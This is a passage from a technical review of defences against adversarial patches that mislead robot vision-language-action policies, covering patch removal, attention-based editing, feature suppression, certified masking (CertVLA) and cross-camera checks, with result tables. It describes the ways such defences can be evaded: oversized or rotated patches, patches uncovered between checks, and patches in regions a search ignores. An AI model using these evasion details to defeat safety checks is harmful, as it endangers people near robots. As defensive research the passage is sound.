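Here p(a) is the share of pixels with value a in the first window, p(b) is the share with value b in the second, and p(a, b) is the share of positions where the first window has a and the second has b. For two windows that are half dark and half bright, the result is 1 bit if the dark pixels occupy the same positions in both, and 0 if the positions are unrelated. A window showing a sticker should score low against one showing the table it is on.

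The published formulas still keep the areas that score high. This may be because the estimate for a small window is high wherever pixel values vary a lot, whether or not the windows are related. If so, the measure mostly detects busy textures, which are common in patches but also in tiled walls and printed packaging.

To find differences in image quality, PAD recompresses the image at several settings and measures how much each area changes, since areas that were processed differently beforehand change by different amounts. This works best when the patch was pasted in digitally. A camera records a printed patch together with the table, and Jing and colleagues found this cue weaker than mutual information in such cases. Experiments in LIBERO, which paste the patch in, may therefore overstate how well PAD works on printed patches.

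PAD adds the two maps together, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks. It then gets exact outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general program for outlining whatever is in an image. PAD blackens every outlined shape that lies at least half inside the remaining area.

Removing a patch can work very well on photographs of people. A noisy patch of 100 × 100 pixels lowered one standard detector's accuracy score from 96.1 to 3.8, and PAD brought it back to 96.3. Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to remove. With another detector, PAD raised the score from 38.3 to 79.0 for one such patch, but only from 36.0 to 42.0 for another.

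*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD independently and found less favourable results. It used INRIA, the photo set from PAD's original evaluation, and four sets of high-resolution driving images. With PAD, attack success fell by three to six percentage points on three of the five sets and rose on the other two, in one case from 38% to 51%. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blackened buildings behind the pedestrians. Robot policies use small images, so the misses may not carry over, but PAD may well still mistake background for patches. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues themselves criticize patch removal for neglecting such false alarms, which they attribute to a lack of understanding of what the image shows.

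APEX, the defence in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, searches smaller areas to reduce background interference. It examines only the places where an object detector has at least 10% confidence that there is a person or other protected object. It combines a mutual-information map of the blurred image with a map of abrupt edges, again uses SAM to outline the patch, and fills the removed area with plausible background instead of black. The edge map would detect little of a patch without a visible boundary. For one type of natural-looking patch, APEX located 62% of the patches and PAD located 40%.

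Searching near the detected objects makes sense when the attacker wants to hide a person, because the patch has to be on or near that person. But a patch that disturbs a robot can lie in an empty corner of the table, where this search could miss it. Neither program is made to find misleading scene text.

Speed is another obstacle. APEX needs 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one professional graphics card. Jiayimei Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.2 seconds by processing different images in parallel on eight cards. This helps with a backlog of surveillance footage, but not with a robot in a closed loop, because the robot must act on each image before it can capture the next.

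### Editing only what changes the actions

A robot's software can test whether a region of the camera image affects what the robot is about to do. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a method based on this idea that was designed for ordinary clutter, not attacks.

At the start of an episode, GPT-4o, a general image-and-text model from OpenAI, uses the camera image and the instruction to list what the task does not require, such as an orange or a blue towel. A segmentation program outlines these objects. BYOVLA then blurs one of them at a time, runs the policy on the blurred image, and measures how far the predicted movement shifts on average over the action chunk. The threshold is 2 millimetres, so if blurring the orange shifts the movement by 3 millimetres, an image editor paints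 the orange out. If blurring the towel shifts it by 1 millimetre, the towel stays.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a policy much smaller than OpenVLA, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without clutter. Adding five irrelevant objects reduced its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to about its normal level over 30 trials. Painting out everything irrelevant did not restore it, probably because Octo's training images contained clutter, so a scene with many painted-over areas resembled them less than a cluttered one did.

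OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every trial without clutter and in about 60% of trials with clutter. BYOVLA raised the success rate with clutter by 20 to 25 percentage points, which is only three or four more successes in the 15 trials run per condition. GPT-4o often failed to list some of the pot lids on the stove.

An adversarial patch on the table looks like an ideal target for removal, because the task does not need it and it strongly affects the robot's actions. Hancock and colleagues did not test one, and an attacker could exploit gaps in their set-up. GPT-4o might leave the patch off its list, as it did with the lids. The main experiments also ran the sensitivity test only once, at the start, so the test would miss a patch that came into view later. Repeating it would be slow, since outlining, probing and painting took about two seconds with Octo.

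### Using the policy's own responses

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no additional models. It relies on signals that OpenVLA already produces (its attention to the image tiles and the probabilities of its action tokens), along with the joint angles and the known position of the camera. It needs some normal images to set its thresholds but no examples of patches.

The search for a patch starts with attention, but strong attention alone is weak evidence because the gripper and the carrot attract it too. RECLAIM keeps a running average of each tile's share of the attention and divides it by how much that share fluctuates, so tiles that hold attention steadily, as a patch does, score higher. If two tiles both average 2%, one that varies by half a percentage point scores 4, while one that varies by two points scores 1.

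The robot's arm may also draw steady attention. RECLAIM therefore uses the joint angles to calculate where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and lowers the attention scores there. A tile they fill completely keeps 37% of its score. The program then outlines up to five regions of the remaining attention.

A carrot lying still could easily be one of the five regions. To decide between them, RECLAIM tries nine edits on each, including several strengths of grey and blur and a simple form of inpainting, which fills a region from its edges inwards. This gives up to 45 altered versions of the image, and OpenVLA processes every one. RECLAIM keeps an edit as a candidate only if the region held a good deal of attention beforehand, the edit removes enough of that attention, and the policy still produces a valid action. A different type of edit to the same region must also leave similar attention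 on the rest of the scene, which makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of one edit.

RECLAIM ranks the surviving edits by

score = relative drop in attention + 0.3 × d / (s + |d|)

where d is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is a scale set from normal images. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when the probabilities spread over many action tokens and low when one token dominates. If greying out a region cuts its share of the attention from 0.20 to 0.04, the relative drop is 0.80. If the policy also becomes less certain by an amount equal to s, the second term is −0.15 and the score is 0.65. Inpainting that cuts the share only to 0.05 but makes the policy more certain by the same amount scores 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90, and wins.

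The weight of 0.3 means attention counts for more than certainty. Covering the carrot would also reduce the attention to it. Certainty would probably fall as a result, but that could lower the score by at most 0.3. RECLAIM applies further checks before it adopts an edit, and leaves the image unchanged if no edit passes.

The program runs this full comparison only once every 20 steps. In between, it reuses the chosen edit and checks at each step that the arm has not moved into the region and that the actions are still valid. If a check fails, it stops editing until the next full comparison. It also stores up to three regions with the edits that worked there, for up to 120 steps, and tests them again alongside the new candidates in case the next search misses those regions.

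### What RECLAIM recovers and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA in LIBERO with a UADA patch of 50 × 50 pixels. Each of the 40 tasks had two starting arrangements and three patch positions, so every defence was tested on 240 attacked episodes, except APEX, which they ran on only two suites. The rows without a patch are based on 80 episodes.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All | Mean time per step |
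|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 85.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 68.8% | – |
| No patch, RECLAIM | 85.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 67.5% | – |
| UADA, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 s |
| UADA, PAD | 26.7% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% | 40.8% | 2.42 s |
| UADA, APEX | – | 41.7% | 53.3% | – | – | 6.26 s |
| UADA, RECLAIM | 38.3% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% | 0.55 s |

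RECLAIM's recovery ratio is 0.77 and PAD's is 0.59. The overall 12-point difference between them is larger than chance would normally produce in 240 episodes, but the eight-point differences on Object and Goal are not. PAD does surprisingly well for a method that uses no knowledge about robots. It might be more useful than its reputation suggests if it were faster. The time in the table already includes a speed-up by Zhu and colleagues, who estimate that the original program takes 10.6 seconds per step.

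With the same settings, RECLAIM raised the success rate from 3.3% to 53.8% against EDPA, from 0% to 54.6% against the transferable patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, and from 8.8% to 38.3% against UPA. The improvement against all three is encouraging because the program had no information about which attack would be used.

RECLAIM's benefit did not carry over to NORA, a smaller policy that also outputs actions as tokens. NORA succeeded in 61.3% of episodes without a patch and 37.1% with one. RECLAIM raised the success rate with a patch only to 40.1%, a recovery ratio of 0.13, and chance could easily account for a gain of three points. The published figure of 40.12% cannot come from 240 episodes, since 96 successes would give 40.00% and 97 would give 40.42%. It would fit 69 successes in 172 episodes, so part of the run may be missing.

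Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the program and found that the memory mattered most. Without it, RECLAIM searched again at every step, and success under UADA fell from 52.9% to 4.2%, even though the policy processed more than four times as many images. The edited area also overlapped the patch far less, which suggests that a single search is unreliable and that the program succeeds by keeping a good result. Success was 7.1% when the program edited all candidate regions without comparing them, 47.9% when it used only inpainting, and 50.4% when it ignored the arm's position. The last two results are close enough to the full version's that the differences could be due to chance.

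Without a patch, RECLAIM lowered average success by only 1.3 points, because slightly better results on Object and Goal partly offset a drop on Long from 50% to 30%. A fall from ten successes to six in 20 episodes would mean little on its own, but Zhu and colleagues also tested two harmless patches, a plain grey square and a version of the UADA patch with its pixels shuffled. RECLAIM lowered success on Long by 25 points with each of them (60 episodes per patch). Across all three conditions, the undefended policy completed 68 of 140 Long episodes and the defended one completed 34. A long task gives the program more opportunities to cover something the robot needs.

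The delay is also uneven, which the mean time per step does not show. An ordinary step takes 0.26 seconds, about the same as without a defence, but each full comparison takes 5.9 seconds. A simulator waits for the comparison to finish, but a real arm at this speed would alternate between moving for about five seconds and stopping for about six. A Long episode that used all its 520 steps would last nearly five minutes instead of a little over two.

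A six-second delay is mostly a nuisance when the robot is handling a carrot on a table. It is a serious problem if anything else in the scene moves, because the robot's next action is based on an image that is six seconds old. A person may have reached into the workspace since then, or a conveyor may have carried the object away. The arm also has to hold still while it waits. If it kept moving at ten centimetres per second, for example, it would travel more than half a metre before the next command. Tasks such as pouring or catching allow no pause.

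Because all the altered images come from a single camera image, several graphics cards could process them at once and shorten the wait. The interval between comparisons would remain, though, so a patch that someone uncovers just after one comparison could affect the robot's actions for up to 19 steps before the next one. Judging by Wu and colleagues' recovery experiments, that is long enough to ruin many episodes.

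In all these tests, the patch stayed at one spot in the image, which suits RECLAIM because it looks for steady attention and remembers regions by their position. With a wrist camera, the patch would move around the image. Policies that output continuous numbers have no action tokens from which to calculate uncertainty, so RECLAIM would need a substitute for them. Zhu and colleagues did not test RECLAIM against an adaptive attack or on a real robot, and it provides no certificate, unlike some methods that mask parts of the image.

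### Suppressing a feature inside the policy

An attack also leaves traces in the numbers that the policy computes from the image, so a defence can change those numbers instead of the image. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on π0.5, a successor of π0, and on SmolVLA, a compact open-source policy.

To find which of the policy's internal numbers change when a patch is present, they first trained a sparse autoencoder on normal episodes. This small network rewrites a long list of internal numbers as a sum of a few features, each with a fixed direction and a variable strength. They then switched a UADA patch on and off during ten further episodes and chose the feature whose strength changed most consistently with the patch.

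A detector, which is a simple statistical classifier at an earlier layer of the policy, estimates at each step whether a patch is in view. If it is, the defence changes the representation of every token:

new representation = old representation − λ × strength × direction

With a strength of 5 and λ = 0.2, the defense subtracts one unit of the feature's direction when the detector finds a patch, and otherwise changes nothing. Horiba and colleagues do not report how much delay this adds, but one classification and one subtraction should take very little time compared with running the policy.

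They ran 500 episodes per condition on LIBERO's Long suite. The patch was not always in view, but appeared 3 or 10 times per episode for 10 frames at a time:

| Policy and number of appearances | No defence | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 3 | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5, 10 | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| SmolVLA, 3 | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, 10 | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

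Only the improvement from 26.0% to 32.4% is larger than the sampling error. For π0.5 with three appearances, the gain is 2.4 points, but it would need to be about six to rule out chance. Both gains on SmolVLA are smaller. Even the 6.4-point gain is not very certain, because the chance that at least one result looks significant by accident is higher with four comparisons than with one. When Horiba and colleagues replaced the detector with perfect knowledge of when the patch was visible, success in the condition with the 6.4-point gain was 29.2%, lower than the 32.4% with the imperfect detector. Perfect knowledge should not make the defense worse, so this 3.2-point difference is most likely noise, and it is half as large as the gain.

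The detector is necessary because constantly suppressing the feature lowers success when no patch is present, from 54.4% to 35.2% on π0.5 and from 41.4% to 19.0% on SmolVLA. The policy evidently uses information in this feature during normal operation, so suppressing it does some damage even while counteracting the patch. With the detector, π0.5 kept its normal performance, while SmolVLA's success fell to 36.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

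This also helps to explain the result for a patch that stays in view, as a sheet of paper on a table usually would. With such a patch, the success rate on π0.5 fell from 12.4% without a defence to 9.0% with it, and to 7.4% with perfect detection. The method has so far helped only against intermittent attacks.

Suppression worked much better against an unoptimized picture of a robot gripper, which Horiba and colleagues had used to train the detector. With ten appearances, this picture lowered π0.5's success to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% under UADA, and suppression raised it to 33.6%. Perhaps a second gripper in the image corresponds to a feature that is easy to isolate, whereas an optimized pattern disturbs many features at once. The result also fits Xu and colleagues' observation that their optimized patches contained shapes like a robot arm.

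The detector may prove more useful than the suppression. During the attacked episodes, it flagged 82% to 85% of the frames with a UADA patch and fewer than 1% of the others. It responds to a type of texture rather than to an attack, since it flagged every frame with a patch of random noise but only 2% to 6% of those with a plain black or white patch. At the lower of the two measured false-alarm rates, 0.39%, a robot that stopped at every alarm would halt about twice in a 520-step episode with no patch. That is too often, so an operator would probably require several alarms in a row before stopping the robot.

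## Can protection be proved for every patch up to a given size?

Purification programs have to locate the patch, and an attacker who knows the program can try to mislead it. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within a stated bound. Here, that means any pattern, in any position, that fits inside a square of a given size. The basic method comes from image classification, and *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to robot policies.

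### Covering every position

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, protect programs that assign labels to photographs. They move an opaque square across the image in regular steps and treat each position as a separate mask. If the square is large enough and the steps are small enough, any patch up to the chosen size lies wholly under at least one mask. The condition is

patch size ≤ mask size − stride + 1

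where the stride is the distance in pixels between neighbouring masks. Take a single row of pixels, a mask three pixels wide and a stride of two. The first mask hides pixels 0 to 2 and the next hides pixels 2 to 4. A two-pixel patch always fits under one of them, but a three-pixel patch on pixels 1 to 3 sticks out of both. The formula gives the same limit, 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. For a real image, it applies separately to height and width.

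At least one of the masked images is therefore free of the patch, but PatchCleanser still has to identify it. Suppose a photograph shows a cup and a patch makes the classifier answer "toaster". With the mask that hides the patch, the answer is "cup", and with most of the others it is still "toaster". PatchCleanser takes each image whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the first mask hid the patch, the answer should stay "cup" under every second mask, and PatchCleanser returns that label. If the first mask left the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide it and change the answer, so PatchCleanser rejects the label. If it rejects every minority label, it returns the majority label.

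This always gives the right label if the classifier recognizes the clean photograph under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues can check that condition in advance on labelled photographs. With 36 masks and a square patch covering 2% of the image, 62.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, met the condition. Accuracy without a patch was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. The share of photographs that met the condition fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image, because larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object.

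### From labels to movements

Unlike labels such as "cup", predicted movements almost never match exactly from one mask to the next. A policy might move the gripper 10.0 millimetres with one mask and 10.3 with another, and both could be fine. Requiring exact agreement would reject nearly every action, while a loose tolerance would let a patch steer the arm. The normal amount of disagreement also depends on what the masks hide, since covering the carrot changes the action more than covering an empty part of the table.

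A second difficulty is that a robot's action changes the next image, whereas a classifier can label each photograph independently. Protecting one action in this closed loop therefore guarantees little about the whole task. A 520-step episode with eight actions per chunk requires 65 queries to the policy. If each query independently had a 99% chance of passing a test, all 65 would pass in only 52% of episodes.

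PatchCleanser's certificate also relies on a test set that people have labeled with the correct answers. A robot has no such labels when it has to decide, during a task, whether to trust an action.

### How CertVLA checks an action

CertVLA applies mask i to the camera input and gets an action chunk, A_i, from the policy. It then keeps that mask in place, adds every mask j in turn, and gets a prediction A_{i,j} for each. If all of these are close enough to A_i, the robot executes A_i and the query counts as certified. As soon as one differs too much, CertVLA abandons mask i and tries the next. If no mask passes, the robot executes the single-mask prediction with the smallest disagreement found so far, and the whole episode loses its certificate.

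"Close enough" requires a measure of distance. For the two-mask prediction A and the single-mask prediction B, it is

d(A, B) = average of |A − B| / η(B)

The average covers every number in every action the robot will execute before the next query. For each number, η(B) is the distance from B's value to the farther end of the permitted range. If the range is −1 to 1, B is 0.2 and A is 0.5, then η(B) is 1.2 and the contribution is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25.

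CertVLA then divides this distance by what is normal for the particular pair of masks:

z_{i,j} = d(A_{i,j}, A_i) / (Q_{i,j} + ε)

Q_{i,j} is the 95th percentile of the same distance in episodes without a patch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose Q is 0.02 for a pair of masks over empty table and 0.10 for a pair that hides the carrot. A distance of 0.05 then gives a score of 2.5 in the first case, which is suspicious, and 0.5 in the second, which is ordinary.

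The score for a whole episode combines these values:

S = max over queries [ min over first masks i ( max over second masks j of z_{i,j} ) ]

The formula's innermost term is the largest disagreement between a first mask and any second mask. Only one first mask has to pass, so CertVLA takes the lowest of these values as the query's score. Every query has to pass, so S is the highest query score in the episode. For example, if three first masks have largest disagreements of 2.1, 1.1 and 1.7, the query scores 1.1. If the only other query in the episode scores 1.3, S is 1.3.

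### Setting the tolerance

An episode passes if S is no larger than a threshold τ. Lu and colleagues set τ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known error rate. They run n further episodes without a patch, separate from those used for Q, sort the scores, and choose

τ = the k-th smallest score, with k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of clean episodes that the test may reject. With 19 episodes and α = 0.05, k is 19 and τ is the highest score. With α = 0.5, k is 10 and τ is the median.

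The reasoning requires only that the new episode be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 20 was equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest ten at least half the time. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that this result is exact even for small samples. But *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so the rate can be lower for an unlucky calibration set or an unusual kitchen.

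This guarantee covers only false alarms. An α of 0.05 would mean that at most 5% of episodes without a patch fail the test, not that the robot resists 95% of attacks. A smaller α gives a larger τ, which reduces false alarms but allows a patch to shift the actions further before the test rejects them.

Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments, which means up to half of normal episodes can end without a certificate in exchange for a tight tolerance. That setting would hardly be practical for an operator who wanted the robot to stop whenever a query failed.

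### Why the patch's content does not matter

Suppose a patch lies on the table in view of only one camera, and CertVLA has accepted the action it predicted with mask 7. Mask 7 may not hide the patch, but the masks cover every position, so another one does, say mask 12. To be accepted, the action had to pass a check against the prediction made with masks 7 and 12 together. In that doubly masked image, the fill colour replaces every pixel of the patch, so the image is the same as it would be without the patch, and the attacker cannot influence the prediction. Because the action passed the check, what the robot executes differs from this patch-free prediction by at most τ × (Q_{7,12} + ε).

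CertVLA doesn't need to identify mask 12 because it checks every possible second mask. The argument doesn't depend on the patch's colours or how someone designed it, so it holds for an attacker who knows the policy, the masks and the threshold. Such an attacker can still make the checks fail, and the robot then acts without a certificate. The argument also allows the patch to move between queries, as long as it always fits the size limit.

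Lu and colleagues prove that, at every query in a certified episode, the robot's action was close to a prediction made without the patch in the same situation. The robot may still have followed a different path from the one it would have taken without an attack, because each action may deviate within the tolerance and the next query starts from the resulting position. CertVLA compares the new action only with a patch-free prediction from that position.

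Proving that the robot completes its task requires a further assumption, called dual-mask rollout correctness, that every episode whose actions all stay within the tolerance of some patch-free two-mask prediction ends in success. Much of the guarantee depends on this assumption, which is hard to check. Xiang and colleagues can verify their corresponding condition on a photograph by trying a finite number of mask pairs, but here the condition covers every possible sequence of slightly altered actions, which is too many to try.

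Limiting the size of each deviation may not be enough protection, because Wu and colleagues found that a patch's errors are harder to undo than random errors of the same size. They also found that a patch tends to push in a consistent direction. On LIBERO's Long suite, the errors at consecutive queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for a random patch. These errors came from an undefended policy and may have been much larger than CertVLA's tolerance allows, but small errors repeated 65 times in a similar direction could still add up to a large one.

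### The cost in computation

The number of masks determines how long the robot waits. Lu and colleagues use a 224-pixel image, a 38-pixel patch and 75-pixel masks when they vary the settings. With these values, the covering rule allows a stride of 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels. Masks starting at pixels 0, 38, 76, 114 and 149 cover one side, so the whole image needs 5 × 5 = 25 masks.

CertVLA's published algorithm starts with one prediction from the unmasked image. If the first mask passes, the algorithm needs one single-mask prediction and 25 two-mask predictions, for a total of 1 + 1 + 25 = 27. The worst case takes 1 + 25 + 25 × 25 = 651 predictions. It occurs when every mask before the final one fails only at its last check, and the final mask either does the same or passes.

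The main text of the paper gives no measured delay, but timings for single queries give a rough idea. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TurboVLA*, timed several policies on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Multiplying their results by the number of evaluations, and ignoring the time for the masking itself, gives:

| Policy | One evaluation | 27 evaluations | 651 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
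| OpenVLA | 0.20 s | 5.5 s | 132 s |
| π0 | 0.22 s | 5.9 s | 143 s |
| π0.5 | 0.24 s | 6.4 s | 155 s |

These values depend on software settings. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports 0.31 seconds per evaluation for π0.5 with three cameras and without compiling the code, which would make it run faster. At that rate, 27 evaluations take 8.5 seconds.

A robot that moves for 0.4 seconds per chunk, as with OpenVLA-OFT, would then wait about six seconds for the next chunk, even if the first mask passed every time. RECLAIM's full comparison takes about as long but runs only once every 20 steps. CertVLA must repeat its checks at every query, because one unchecked query would invalidate the certificate for the episode.

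Some of this work is avoidable. If two masks use the same fill colour, applying mask 7 and then mask 12 gives the same image as applying them in the reverse order. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) therefore checks each pair only once when certifying a classifier. Storing and reusing predictions in the same way would lower CertVLA's maximum from 651 to 326. The masked images are also independent, so several graphics cards could process them in parallel.

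A faster policy would help more. Xie and colleagues' TurboVLA needs 31 milliseconds per query, which would cut the time for 27 evaluations to 0.84 seconds. That is still twice as long as the resulting movement, and nobody seems to have tested TurboVLA with masks.

### Success with and without a certificate

Lu and colleagues tested four policies in LIBERO against printed-style patches and against adversarial textures, which cover the surface of an object. "Defended" below is the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task under attack with CertVLA running. "Certified" counts only those successes in which every query also passed. The values are averages over the four suites:

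| Policy | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Texture: defended | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. Under the texture attack, OpenVLA succeeded in only 37% of Long episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 40%. On Spatial, π0 completed 82% of episodes under the patch attack, but only 36% of all episodes were certified. In most of the uncertified episodes, at least one query failed the test but the robot still finished the task.

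These results don't include the undefended policies under the same attacks, so readers can't calculate a recovery ratio. This matters most for π0, because one of the two patch attacks that Lu and colleagues cite, the transferable patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, has little effect on it. Without any defence, π0 succeeded in 92.0% of episodes with no patch, 86.0% with a patch made from simulated footage and 83.5% with one made from real footage. If that was the attack used here, CertVLA's 83.5% is no improvement, but if the patch was optimized against π0 itself, the improvement could be large.

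The evidence that CertVLA helps is stronger for OpenVLA-OFT. The same transferable patch, made from real footage, reduced its success rate to 61.5% without a defence, below the 94.0% with CertVLA.

OpenVLA's result is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to work with two masks on the image. The proof holds however the policy was trained, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* makes the same point about classifiers. But the fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 94.0% of attacked episodes, while the original succeeds in 76.5% of episodes with no attack. On Long, the rates are 88% and 53.7%. The extra training must have improved the policy itself, so some of the 94.0% comes from that training rather than from checking actions. Testing the fine-tuned policy under attack without CertVLA would have separated the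 two effects.

The calibration results are also odd. With α at 0.5, a new clean episode should pass about half the time. *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) gives an upper limit of about 1 − α + 1/n when no two scores are equal. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's episodes passed under attack, and there is no obvious reason why an attack would make the predictions agree better. Most likely, the test episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes, perhaps because the calibration episodes were harder or because the robot executed unmasked actions in them. A small calibration set can also produce a loose threshold by chance. The proof of agreement still holds because it applies to every value of τ, but the 50% setting evidently doesn't predict how often a robot loses its certificate.

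The table also omits episodes that passed every check and still failed the task. These would test the assumption of dual-mask rollout correctness most directly, since a single one would show that it doesn't always hold.

Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical pick-and-place task, using one arm of a two-armed Piper robot with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Each condition had ten trials. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch, and 60% with a patch and CertVLA. Only 30% of the trials were both successful and certified. The recovery ratio is 0.4, but the improvement is two trials out of ten. If CertVLA had no effect and the robot succeeded half the time with or without it, CertVLA would still lead by at least two trials in about a quarter of such tests. The certified share is just as uncertain, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true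 rate from about 7% to 65%.

### Which patches fit the limit

The certificate covers only patches within its size limit. A square of 38 × 38 pixels covers 2.9% of a 224 × 224 image. Both patch attacks that Lu and colleagues cite normally use patches of 50 × 50 pixels, or about 5% of the image, which would exceed the 38-pixel limit. Wang and colleagues chose this size as a compromise between strength and stealth, and it is also the default in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. The main text of *CertVLA* says that every attack has to stay within the limit, but it doesn't state which limit applied in the main experiments or how large the attacking patches were.

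Both ways of closing the gap have drawbacks. Certifying a 50-pixel patch with 75-pixel masks reduces the stride to 26 pixels and requires 7 × 7 = 49 masks, so each query takes between 51 and 2,451 evaluations. Lu and colleagues found that both defended and certified success fall as the certified patch size grows. Using a smaller patch instead makes the attack easier to withstand. In the transferable-patch experiments, undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.8% of episodes when the patch covered 3% of the image and in 61.5% when it covered 5%.

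A printed patch also changes size in the image as the camera moves. A sheet that spans 38 pixels in the wrist camera's view from 30 centimetres away spans about 76 from 15 centimetres, so it can exceed the limit just as the gripper nears an object. Rotation matters too, because the masks are upright squares. A square patch turned by 45 degrees fits within a 38-pixel limit only if its sides are at most about 27 pixels long.

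Textures are even harder to fit within the size limit. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) colour the whole surface of an object and optimize the colours for many viewpoints and the full length of the task, causing failure rates of up to 96.7%. The pattern covers the entire visible part of the object, so it grows in the wrist camera's view as the robot reaches for it, and a mask that hides the texture must also hide the object. If the robot still succeeds, it may be using the other camera, or it may have learned from LIBERO's demonstrations roughly where the object tends to be. In the second case, the results would not carry over to a table where the object's position is less predictable. Attacks that cover larger surfaces, such as a whole tabletop, exceed the size limit.

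Using two cameras complicates the proof. Lu and colleagues require the patch to fit the size limit in each defended view, but the proof also depends on a second mask that removes the patch from everything the policy receives. The patch usually appears at different positions in the two images, so masks at the same position in both could hide it in one and miss it in the other. Pairing every mask position in one view with every position in the other would solve this, but with 25 positions per view it would require 625 combined masks and up to 391,251 evaluations per query. The paper's main text defines the masks for a single region and does not explain how the defense pairs them across views.

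CertVLA cannot detect when a patch exceeds the size limit. If an oversized patch shifts the single-mask prediction and all the two-mask predictions by similar amounts, every check passes, and the program marks the query as certified even though the proof no longer applies.

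## Can a second camera or the robot's own sensors expose an attack?

CertVLA's checks all use the same camera images, but many robot arms also carry a second camera on the wrist, and nearly all measure their own joint angles.

Engineers can use a second camera or the robot's own sensors in two ways. They can feed the extra data to the policy and hope that the policy relies on it when the first camera is misleading, or they can have a separate program compare the sources and raise an alarm when they disagree. The first method produces no warning, because the policy outputs an action whether or not its inputs agree.

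Some research on "consistency" between views uses the extra views as additional training inputs, not to check for attacks. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), for example, trains the policy on several viewpoints so that it learns to give the same action from each. The method doesn't change the deployed policy's inputs, and no program compares views while the robot is working.

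### How much an intact camera helps

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured what a second camera achieves by itself. They ran the undefended OpenVLA-OFT, which has an external camera and a wrist camera, with an EDPA patch in one view or in both. Each result comes from 500 episodes:

| Camera under attack | Success on Goal | Success on Long |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| External only | 88.8% | 68.4% |
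| Wrist only | 61.4% | 48.2% |
| Both | 22.2% | 10.0% |

The intact camera helps. If the two patches acted independently, the fraction of normal success remaining under both would be the product of the fractions remaining under each. On Goal, success falls from 97.2% to 88.8% with the external patch alone and to 61.4% with the wrist patch alone. These fractions are 0.91 and 0.63, so success with both patches should be about 0.91 × 0.63 × 97.2% = 56%, but the measured value is 22.2%. On Long, the same calculation gives 35%, against a measured 10.0%. The policy seems to rely on the intact view when only one is attacked, although the combined errors may also simply exceed what it can recover from.

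The wrist camera is more vulnerable than the external camera, especially on Goal, where attacking it lowers performance by 36 points, compared with eight for the external camera. It is also harder to attack, because a sheet on a real table is in its view for only part of the movement. But a sheet next to the target object could appear in both views just before the robot grasps it.

### When the cameras disagree

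A patch is only one way to make a camera unreliable. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) is a benchmark that corrupts what one camera delivers while the other remains correct, without any optimized attack. It covers six policies, three of them VLA policies and three that also learn to predict how the scene will develop, such as LaWAM. Each was trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Three of its tests concern the relation between the cameras:

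- A stale view shows the past. The camera's images arrive with a fixed delay, freeze, or repeat earlier footage.
- A missing view shows nothing new. The policy receives only the other camera's image, sometimes with a constant picture or a copy of the remaining view in the empty place.
- Contradictory views are both up to date, but an edit to one of them makes them disagree about how many objects there are, whether an object exists, where it is, or what state it is in.

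Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, success with stale and missing views was:

| Policy | Normal | External stale | Wrist stale | External missing | Wrist missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 37.2% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% | 48.8% | 7.6% |
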